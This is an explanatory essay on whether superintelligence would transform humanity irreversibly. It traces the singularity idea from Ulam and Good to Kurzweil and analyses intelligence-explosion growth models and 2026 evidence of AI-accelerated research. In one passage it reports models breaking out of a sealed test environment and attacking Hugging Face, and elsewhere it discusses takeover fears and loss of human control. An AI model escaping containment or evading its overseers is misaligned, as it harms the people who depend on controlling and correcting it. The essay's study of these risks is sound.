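# Whether superintelligence would transform humans irreversibly, and what civilisation would look like afterwards

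## What is claimed and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which superhuman intelligence makes change too fast or too deep for human affairs to continue as before. Most people who expect it think machines will bring it about. In their account, computer systems would become better than people at research, including research into computers, and their discoveries would remake the economy, medicine, the human body and perhaps the human mind. Many writers add that these changes would be irreversible.

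Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. A program that excels only at chess or at proving theorems doesn't count. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. A posthuman is a descendant of humans whose capacities lie far outside the present human range, for instance someone who lives for thousands of years or thinks a thousand times faster than anyone alive now.

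### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled talking with his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing, about the accelerating pace of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which life as people knew it could not go on. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir, and Ulam's paraphrase doesn't make clear which of them came up with the word. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is not well-behaved. For example, 1/x has no value at x = 0, and its magnitude grows without limit as x approaches 0.

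Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines, and von Neumann's worry about technology did not depend on them. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), von Neumann described a crisis that arose because technology had to grow in an environment that had become too small and too badly organised for it.

The idea that machines would overtake humans came from Alan Turing and I. J. Good. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Turing as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Good, a statistician, described how this could happen. Good (1962) started from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the money, and a baby Newton for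 a small percentage more. His argument depends heavily on that last increase in cost being small. Engineers could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a bigger and more economical one, after which he expected science to develop explosively.

The widely quoted version appeared three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. That proviso describes the alignment problem.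 organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, a web collection of his sayings, omits the proviso from the passage, which makes Good sound much more relaxed than he was. He still wanted the machine built, because he thought human survival depended on building it early.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly after. He listed four routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He argued mainly by analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, but humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and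 so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and animals. Vinge insisted that superhuman minds were essential to the singularity. Without them, he thought, von Neumann's acceleration would only produce a glut of technology. His phrase "Post-Human era" refers to a time when humans no longer drive events, which could begin without any human having become posthuman in the sense defined above.

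The claim of irreversibility comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. In its first chapter, available on The Kurzweil Library's site, he defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". He called the period neither utopian nor dystopian and expected it to change everything from business models to death, with a merger of humans and machines at its core. Kurzweil argues that information technology improves exponentially and that the world is near the "knee" of the curve, where the line turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical. This is weak evidence, because an exponential curve has no knee. It multiplies by the same factor every decade, and where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis.

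### Three meanings of one word

The word "singularity" had come to cover so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, sorted them into three schools in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger one.

Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds that technology speeds up its own development, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong form, progress follows smooth curves, from which a careful forecaster can read off the date AI will arrive. Vinge's school, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon after the boundary of a black hole that no light from inside can cross, holds that minds smarter than ours would make the future stranger than new gadgets alone could. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion,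 the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence leads to further improvements. In the strong form, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and progress continues at the speed of transistors until it hits physical limits.

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose somebody extends today's curves to 2099 and describes the computers of that year. If machines take over the research long before then, progress will outpace the curves and those computers will arrive decades early. If nobody can foresee what superhuman minds will do, the description is pointless. So a believer in smooth curves has to reject the intelligence explosion, at least in its violent form, and also the claim that superhuman minds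 make the future unforeseeable.

Kurzweil mixes the schools. In an interview, *Kurzweil, Ray*, he explained "singularity" as a metaphor from physics for an event horizon that is hard to see beyond, yet he also gives a date for it and describes what people will be like when it comes. Yudkowsky mistakenly credits Vinge with coining the word, but Vinge quotes Ulam's sentence and says that von Neumann had used the term.

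The three core claims are compatible. Together they amount to the fairly mild view that change is speeding up, better minds would speed it up further, and the results would be strange. That view doesn't imply a date or a runaway process.

### The claim as a chain of steps

The full claim, that superintelligence would transform humans and their civilisation for good, has six steps:

1. Machines come to exceed the best humans in almost every kind of thinking.
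2. Machines improve machines, so that progress in AI speeds itself up.
3. Science and the economy speed up as well.
4. The resulting technology alters human bodies and minds.
5. Humans lose control of their civilisation.
6. The outcome becomes permanent.

If each step has an 80 percent chance, assuming the steps before it happen, the chance of all six is about 26 percent. An irreversible transformation doesn't need all six, so a sceptic shouldn't treat that figure as its probability.

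Human bodies and minds could change without superintelligence. Two of Vinge's four routes involve enhancing human brains, and human biologists might get a long way on their own in two centuries. AI could start improving itself before it became superintelligent, since it would only need to be good at AI research. It could also improve itself inside laboratories while the rest of the world changed more slowly. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that companies would still have to redesign how they work and governments would still have to build up expertise. If institutions stopped needing human work, humans could lose control without any change to their bodies, perhaps to large numbers of machines no cleverer than they are. Permanent change is also possible with humans in charge, since a government with obedient machines might entrench its rule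 for a very long time.

The suddenness of the changes does depend on the second and third steps. Without them, the same changes may still come, but over several generations, giving people time to argue about each one.

### What "irreversible" can mean

Kurzweil's definition rests on the word "irreversibly" and does not explain it. It has at least three senses.

Some changes are physically impossible to reverse, such as frying an egg. For a civilisation, the clearest example is extinction that leaves no records or tissue from which anyone could start again.

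A change can be irreversible in the sense that undoing it is physically possible but nobody left knows how or has the power to do it. For example, a village church clock of odd design may stay stopped because the one man who understood it died without teaching anybody. A population that had forgotten how to feed itself without machines, or had no means left to overrule them, would be in the same position. This sense of irreversibility is weaker than it sounds, since a patient engineer with enough time could probably work out the clock. Survivors can recover a lost ability as long as they have materials and some written knowledge, and nobody stops them.

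Sometimes the people in charge could reverse the change but no longer want to. For example, if a council closes a street to cars, workmen could remove the bollards in a morning. But once the drivers have moved away and people who like quiet have moved in, the residents who elect the council want the street to stay closed.

A change may be irreversible because the people it changed don't want to undo it, and that may be no loss. Hardly anyone wants to undo literacy, for example. But a procedure that alters people's minds may also make them content with the result. Their satisfaction is then poor evidence that the procedure was a good idea, and the people who would have objected are no longer there to be asked.

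The adoption of farming has already transformed human life irreversibly. Groups of people could go back to foraging, but wild land could not feed eight billion, and no government would order the attempt. That change took thousands of years and involved no superhuman mind, so irreversibility alone doesn't set the singularity apart from earlier history. The singularity would differ in its speed, and in the possibility that reversal becomes physically impossible or that no one able to attempt it remains.

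### Whether anything can be known about afterwards

Vinge called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel an opaque wall across the future. If every one of our models would have to be discarded, we have no basis for describing life after superintelligence.

Yudkowsky argues for the wall with a chess example. To know where Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, would move next, you would have to play at its level. That is true, but a beginner who can't guess any of its moves can still predict that it will win and that its bishops will stay on their diagonals. Even without predicting a player's moves, you can infer something about the outcome from its goal and what it can't do from the rules.

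Physics supplies rules of that kind. Vinge imagines a mind that thinks a million times faster than its human masters. Light takes about 0.067 seconds to go halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to such a mind. Two of these minds on opposite sides of the planet would have to communicate as if by letter, however intelligent they were. The nearest star beyond the sun is over four light years away, so nobody could run a civilisation spread over several stars minute by minute from one capital.

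Competition is the constraint that Vinge can least easily dismiss, because his own argument depends on it. He argues that no government can prevent the singularity, because automation brings such an advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. If rivalry is reliable enough to support that argument, it is odd to stop assuming it after the singularity. Where several powers remain, those that gather and defend resources should tend to outlast those that don't. This reasoning fails if one power ends up with no rivals. The economic constraint is a little more secure, since it requires only scarcity. Even a superintelligence can't spend the same energy on two projects, and things that anyone can copy for almost nothing will be cheap compared with things that nobody can copy, such as land near a star.

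These constraints limit what could happen but don't determine which outcome would occur. For example, a galaxy full of flourishing people and a galaxy with no people are both compatible with the speed of light limit. Most readers care more about what superhuman minds would want. Physics doesn't help predict that, and economics helps only a little, so Vinge's doubt is a serious one here.

He did not hold to the strong version himself. In the same essay he guessed that superhuman minds would communicate at bandwidths far above speech, and would copy and merge parts of themselves. He also argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because within a few millennia it would run out of new thoughts and repeat itself like a "tape loop". Good did much the same. He asked who he was to guess what principles later machines would use, then guessed in the next sentence that people would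 probably build the first one in their own image. The evidence seems to allow a forecast in outline but not in detail.

### The dates, and what happened

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge was more careful, partly because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years predicting it within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 has not yet passed, although the "thirty years" of his abstract ran out in 2023. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives Kurzweil's dates as around 2029 for human-level AI and around 2045 for a merger of humans and computers. He has hardly changed them. Penguin, which publishes his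 later book, says AI will pass human intelligence by the end of this decade, with superintelligence in the 2030s and the singularity by 2045.

One of these forecasts missed and two are still running, which is too few to say much about anyone's skill. Vinge also described what failure would look like. Hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because no one could automate the design work, nothing would ever "wake up", and there would be a golden age but also an end of progress. AI has not gone that way. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports a measure from the research group METR, which rates models by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks they complete half the time. That length rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model generation behind the first ChatGPT, to roughly twelve hours by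 spring 2026. But people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing, as Axios noted in August 2026. A machine that depends on people for all of this does not meet Good's definition.

### The declarations of 2026

Several people who run AI companies announced in 2026 that the singularity had begun, though they don't all mean the same thing by it. They know their own systems better than outsiders do, but such announcements also help them raise money.

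Elon Musk was the first to make this claim. According to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* (2026), he posted in January that the world had entered the singularity and that 2026 was its year. In the summer he repeated the claim and added that AI was already superhuman at many things. This is closest to Vinge's criterion of superhuman minds, but applied to separate abilities. Applied that way it proves little, since even a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic.

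Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He meant accelerating change. In an essay of June 2025 he had described a "gentle singularity", in which one new capability after another becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that in this picture people remain in control and daily life still seems normal. This picture is close to the opposite of what Ulam described, and by its standard it is hard to say what would count as the singularity failing to arrive.

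There are two distinct objections to Altman. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, was responding to an incident that same month in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that OpenAI had been able to shut the models down. His test is for loss of control, the fifth step in the chain, and an intelligence explosion could happen without AI meeting it. An essay from the University of Sydney objects to the word "surpass". It argues that human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, while a model between prompts is a static mathematical object, so the two can't be ranked on a single scale. This objection applies more to Musk's wording than to the idea of a feedback loop, which requires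 only that the machine's research be good.

Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory DeepMind, was more guarded. Axios quotes him as placing humanity "in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that the singularity is near but hasn't arrived. The phrase fits best with the idea of accelerating change, though it could also describe the period before an intelligence explosion.

By the singularity, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, means the intelligence explosion, or its early part. Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026) dates his lecture to finance officials in Bangkok to 17 October and describes the singularity he spoke of as AI development outpacing human control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him at more length, with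 the emphasis on a loop in which AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these allow better AI. He said the year had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". Yet in May, according to The Decoder, he had put the chance of an AI system training a more powerful successor with no human involved at roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028, and only 30 percent by 2027. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) gives the same forecast as "60%+". Unless he changed his mind over the summer, the loop Clark says has begun still depends on human researchers.

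## Whether machine intelligence would improve itself abruptly

In Good's intelligence explosion, machines design better machines, but he left open how large each improvement would be and how long it would take. If the first new machine gains ten points on some scale of ability and each later gain is half the one before, the machines improve forever but never gain twenty points in total. Alternatively, each machine might double the ability of the last but take thirty years to build. Neither case would involve a discontinuous transition, meaning a change so much faster than the earlier trend that institutions can't adjust while it happens.

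### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). By AI he meant a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, by AI+ one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and by AI++ one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
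2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

He added "absent defeaters" to each. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or lack of interest.

Chalmers gave two main reasons for the first premise. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. And if the brain is a machine, a good enough computer could simulate it in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Both reasons are much better evidence that AI is possible than that it will arrive by any particular date.

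Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain perfectly might not be extendible, because someone could do it without understanding why the brain works, and so not know how to make a more intelligent one. The methods behind today's language models look much more extendible, since developers have repeatedly improved the models with more computing power, more data and better training methods.

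The argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise rests on the claim, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can build another that is 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on, fifty such steps multiply the starting level by about 117. But proportionality is an empirical claim about research. The tenth improvement might be far harder to find than the first, and the designer's extra ability might not make up for that.

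Chalmers considered this kind of obstacle but thought the process was more likely to stop for reasons of motivation, for instance because people or machines chose not to build successors. In his argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so someone can accept the whole argument and still expect a gradual change.

### A model of the feedback loop

Economists who study growth have a model that turns the proportionality thesis into something measurable. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a fixed stock of chips can do. Let L be the amount of research labour. Then

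growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) is below 1 if researchers working side by side duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas are to find as software gets better.

While humans do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in step with A. Putting A in place of L gives

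growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

The sign of the exponent then determines whether each software improvement speeds up the next, which happens if λ is larger than β, or slows it, which happens if β is larger. The ratio λ/β, written r and called the returns to research, is the number of doublings of software efficiency that researchers gain for each doubling of their cumulative input. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases with λ = 1, where the first doubling takes one year.

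| β | r | Length of each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.87 times the last | 5.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same as the last | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.19 times the last | 24.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. In the top row they take nearly six years, which is fast but not sudden. Mathematically, the top row ends in a singularity, because infinitely many doublings would fit into about 7.7 years, but real software would hit physical limits long before that. With r at 1.02, the eleventh doubling would take only about 13 percent less time than the first. So an r above 1 means that progress speeds up, but the speed-up could be too mild to notice for years.

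A sudden jump can also happen with r below 1, so a low r would be little reassurance to institutions that had to cope with the change. Take the bottom row, where r is 0.8, and suppose that automation multiplies the research labour by ten overnight. The first doubling now takes about five weeks. Progress then slows, but it takes almost five years to return to its rate before automation, and by then software is 10,000 times more efficient.

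### Estimates of r

Researchers can't observe r directly, so they estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in some field with how fast research effort grew. For example, if efficiency doubles every year while cumulative effort doubles every fifteen months, r is 1.25. Using this sort of method, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, estimated r at roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and roughly 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns. Nearly all such estimates have the same weakness. Companies were also buying far more computers for experiments in those years, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

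Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used the growth model to simulate what would follow once AI could do all of AI research. Their values of r ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and they allowed for an immediate speed-up of 2 to 32 times when AI took over from human researchers. They estimated about a 60 percent chance of more than three years' worth of progress, measured at the recent pace, in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten years' worth.

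Those percentages look more exact than they are. The simulation also depends on an estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits, which came from asking various people to guess and having others review the result. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, one of the pair conceded that the uncertainty about these limits was far bigger than the range used in the simulation. He thought a wider range would put more probability on really dramatic explosions.

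All of this concerns only software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes software improvement as one of three feedback loops. The other two work through better chip designs and more chip factories. The software loop gets the most attention because it is the only one that could run without anyone building new hardware.

### Harder ideas

David Thorstad, another philosopher, made the fullest case against runaway self-improvement in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that sustained acceleration over many generations of machines is an extraordinary claim that needs strong evidence, and he found little in the work of Chalmers or of Nick Bostrom, who wrote the best-known book on superintelligence. His main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took about eighteen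 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

The chip figures support him less than they first seem to. Transistor counts doubled about every two years over those four decades, or roughly twenty times, while the number of researchers grew eighteenfold, which is a little over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but if the chips had been doing the research, they would have improved far faster than the ideas got harder. Chips aren't software, though, and those engineers also had better factories and instruments every year. Still, the growth model already includes diminishing returns as β, so showing that they exist doesn't settle whether they outweigh the gains.

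Thorstad also argued that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things that produce it. For example, computers became exponentially faster while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line. This is a good reason not to treat a thousandfold gain in efficiency as a thousandfold gain in intelligence. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 extra points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Even a steady rise in ratings therefore soon leaves human players with almost no chance of winning.

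### Scarce computing power for experiments

Thorstad's other strong objection concerns bottlenecks, slow steps that limit a whole process however fast the other steps become. Suppose a research project spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes the rest of the work instantaneous. The project then takes a tenth as long, and a better AI can't shorten it further unless it finds a way to use fewer or smaller experiments.

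AI research relies heavily on experiments. Testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, which uses computing time that the company could otherwise sell to customers. A million AI researchers sharing the computers of a thousand human ones might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. But cleverer researchers might choose experiments better, run small tests in place of large ones and stop hopeless runs early. Human researchers already differ a lot in how much they learn from the same budget.

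In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to estimate how easily research labour could substitute for computing power. In their baseline specification the two were substitutes, so abundant AI labour could drive rapid progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Their other specification accounted for frontier experiments growing as the leading models do. There labour and computing power were complements, and scarce chips would stop the acceleration. A reasonable change in one assumption reversed the answer, and with so few companies to study, the data can't establish which assumption is right.

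METR has since published *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether these feedback effects could be strong enough to sustain themselves. "Recursive self-improvement" (RSI) is now the usual name for AI systems building better AI systems.

### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a ladder of intelligence that leads from mice through Einstein to superintelligence. In an open letter to the essayist Scott Alexander, he complained that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that they can extrapolate upwards. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that can know only what it has learned from observation and experiment.

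Alexander replied in October 2026 that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties, and that his argument depends only on this. He pointed out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and that researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. In AI models, according to a study he cites by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. He also recalled that when Pinker doubted that bigger models would become generally smarter, early models couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, but later ones did so easily. He admitted that models are still uneven, but argued that if they improve at everything, they should eventually overtake people even at what the models do worst.

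He borrowed his best illustration from a spoof paper, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which argues that no machine can be bigger than a human because size has many dimensions. It may be unclear whether a snake, which is long but thin, is bigger than a person, but a cruise ship is bigger on any sensible reading.

Alexander is right on the narrow point that comparing successive models overstates the case for one underlying quantity. Each generation had more data, more chips and more training in nearly everything, so even unrelated abilities would improve together and look related. But an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single quantity. Chalmers saw this in 2010 and restated his argument so that it required only some capacity that helps to increase itself, along with other abilities that rise with it. Skill at AI research would qualify. Pinker's remark about observation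 and experiment supports his side better, because it raises the bottleneck problem again, in that even a superb mind has to wait for the result of a three-month training run.

### Measuring AI research by AI

By 2026, part of the argument was about measurements. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. This measure, the R&D Automation Index, shows who does the work, but not whether the work goes faster.

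Counts of output have a similar defect. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' productivity, provided that a line of code is worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. A line may now be worth less, because machine-written programs can be longer than necessary.

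Asking people how much faster they work is even less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.4 to 2 times and their speed 3 times. METR gave reasons to doubt the size of these estimates, and its 2025 trial is another. Experienced programmers in that trial believed AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster when they had taken 19 percent longer. People are probably no better at judging their own speed now, even though the tools have improved enormously.

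Progress in the models is better evidence. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves fitted to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented that method, so the finding is evidence of faster progress but not of a feedback loop. The same goes for the jump that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis posted online, notes that Anthropic credited the jump to human efforts but wouldn't share the details. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought it too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun, since one model is a single data point and a large one-off increase in training compute might explain it.

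### METR inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence came in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had let METR examine its internal data from mid-August to late October and interview about fifteen members of staff. METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It measured improvement on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

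METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain. Most of the help came from AI assisting people, and little came from research that AI did entirely by itself. METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within twelve months. But it wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

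The size of the speed-up is uncertain. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. The pace between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate any speed-up measured against it. METR judged that the true speed-up might be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within its team.

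Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, but the public then has to take the most important number in the debate on trust. METR does not, however, accept payment from the companies it evaluates.

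Anthropic's assessment of its own progress changed between August and November. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI helps to double the pace of improvement over a baseline. The baseline is whichever is faster, the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI or its best sustained rate before it had such help. In August Anthropic judged the acceleration to be below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 using the figures in the unredacted version. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are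 compatible, but Anthropic has kept the basis for its forecast secret, so readers can't check it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam saw no explosion in the making and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's report doesn't refute him, because it came later and covered a different company and a different measure. A company could speed up by giving its researchers thousands of AI assistants, even if each assistant remained poor at research on its own.

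### What a doubled pace would imply

Doubling a company's overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of its researchers, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from both better algorithms and growing training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and if labour and experiments matter equally, research output grows only with the square root of labour. Doubling that output therefore takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

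Cotra then accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She estimates a very roughly tenfold increase in research labour. Anthropic's staff had guessed twelvefold in informal polls, which she finds a surprisingly good match. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and because both figures are rough, their agreement adds little support to either.

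Her reasoning suggests a way to test for a real feedback loop. A one-off gain, such as a good coding assistant that never improved, would raise the pace for a while, but the pace would then fall back towards the old trend as ideas got harder to find. If the pace stays doubled for several years with no extra growth in computing power, AI's contribution must still be rising. If the pace keeps climbing, r is probably above 1, at least for now. A single year of data can't distinguish these cases. But if METR is right about the cause, the year is evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments already limits all progress, because extra labour could not have doubled progress if that were true.

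People can also slow the loop on purpose. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that from late November Anthropic planned to wait fourteen days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. If every generation has to wait at least two weeks, there can be no more than 26 a year, which is still many, but the doublings can't keep getting closer together indefinitely. Dario Amodei, the company's head, recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would allow four to six generations a year. He also wrote that models couldn't yet build their successors without people but might be able to in the near future. However, a wait at one company does little if its rivals don't adopt one, and older models can continue the research in the meantime.

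### Forecasts of when

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz, who quotes him. In lectures that month, Christiano argued that AI was about to automate AI research, as it had already begun to automate mathematics, and this is partly why he fears a takeover. He admits that he has long underestimated the speed of progress, and METR's report was one of two things that had recently changed his mind. Cotra thinks that a naive extrapolation also gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, meaning that r is above 1 and stays there.

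Benjamin Todd extended the curve of Anthropic's automation index and got a slightly later date. As Mowshowitz reports it, Claude would lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Six months of data from one company, rated by the company's own models, is a thin basis for such a curve. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others were more tentative in a September 2026 paper, writing that some extrapolations suggest AI could carry out research projects lasting months by the middle of 2028.

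Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of prediction, and experts outside the companies tend to expect a much longer wait. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. This demanding definition explains part of the longer wait, since AI could speed up its own development long before it met that standard. The panel also answered months before METR's report appeared, and the institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

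## Whether science and the economy would speed up as abruptly

Even if an AI became a thousand times better at designing batteries, people would have the same batteries until somebody built a factory, which needs land, machine tools, a grid connection, trained staff and a permit. Copying software onto existing chips takes seconds, but a new drug or power station takes as long as the slowest thing it depends on. So even if the returns to AI research are well above 1, the rest of the world could change much more slowly than the software.

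AI could still speed up the physical economy by taking over the thinking in science and engineering, so that better designs arrive sooner, and by directing robots that replace manual workers. Those robots could build more robots, along with the factories, mines and power stations that robots need, so the physical economy would have a feedback loop of its own.

### A century of research in a decade

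*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into ten years. Dario Amodei has made a similar forecast for biology. About 80 months passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the bombing of Hiroshima. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about eight months to recognise the danger, debate it and agree on a response.

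Their argument depends on how much thinking gets done. In a summary for Forethought, their research group, they estimate that the cognitive labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by a few percent. If AI did a thousandth as much research as people this year, twentyfold growth would bring it to 2 percent of the human total next year, 40 percent the year after, and eight times the human total the year after that.

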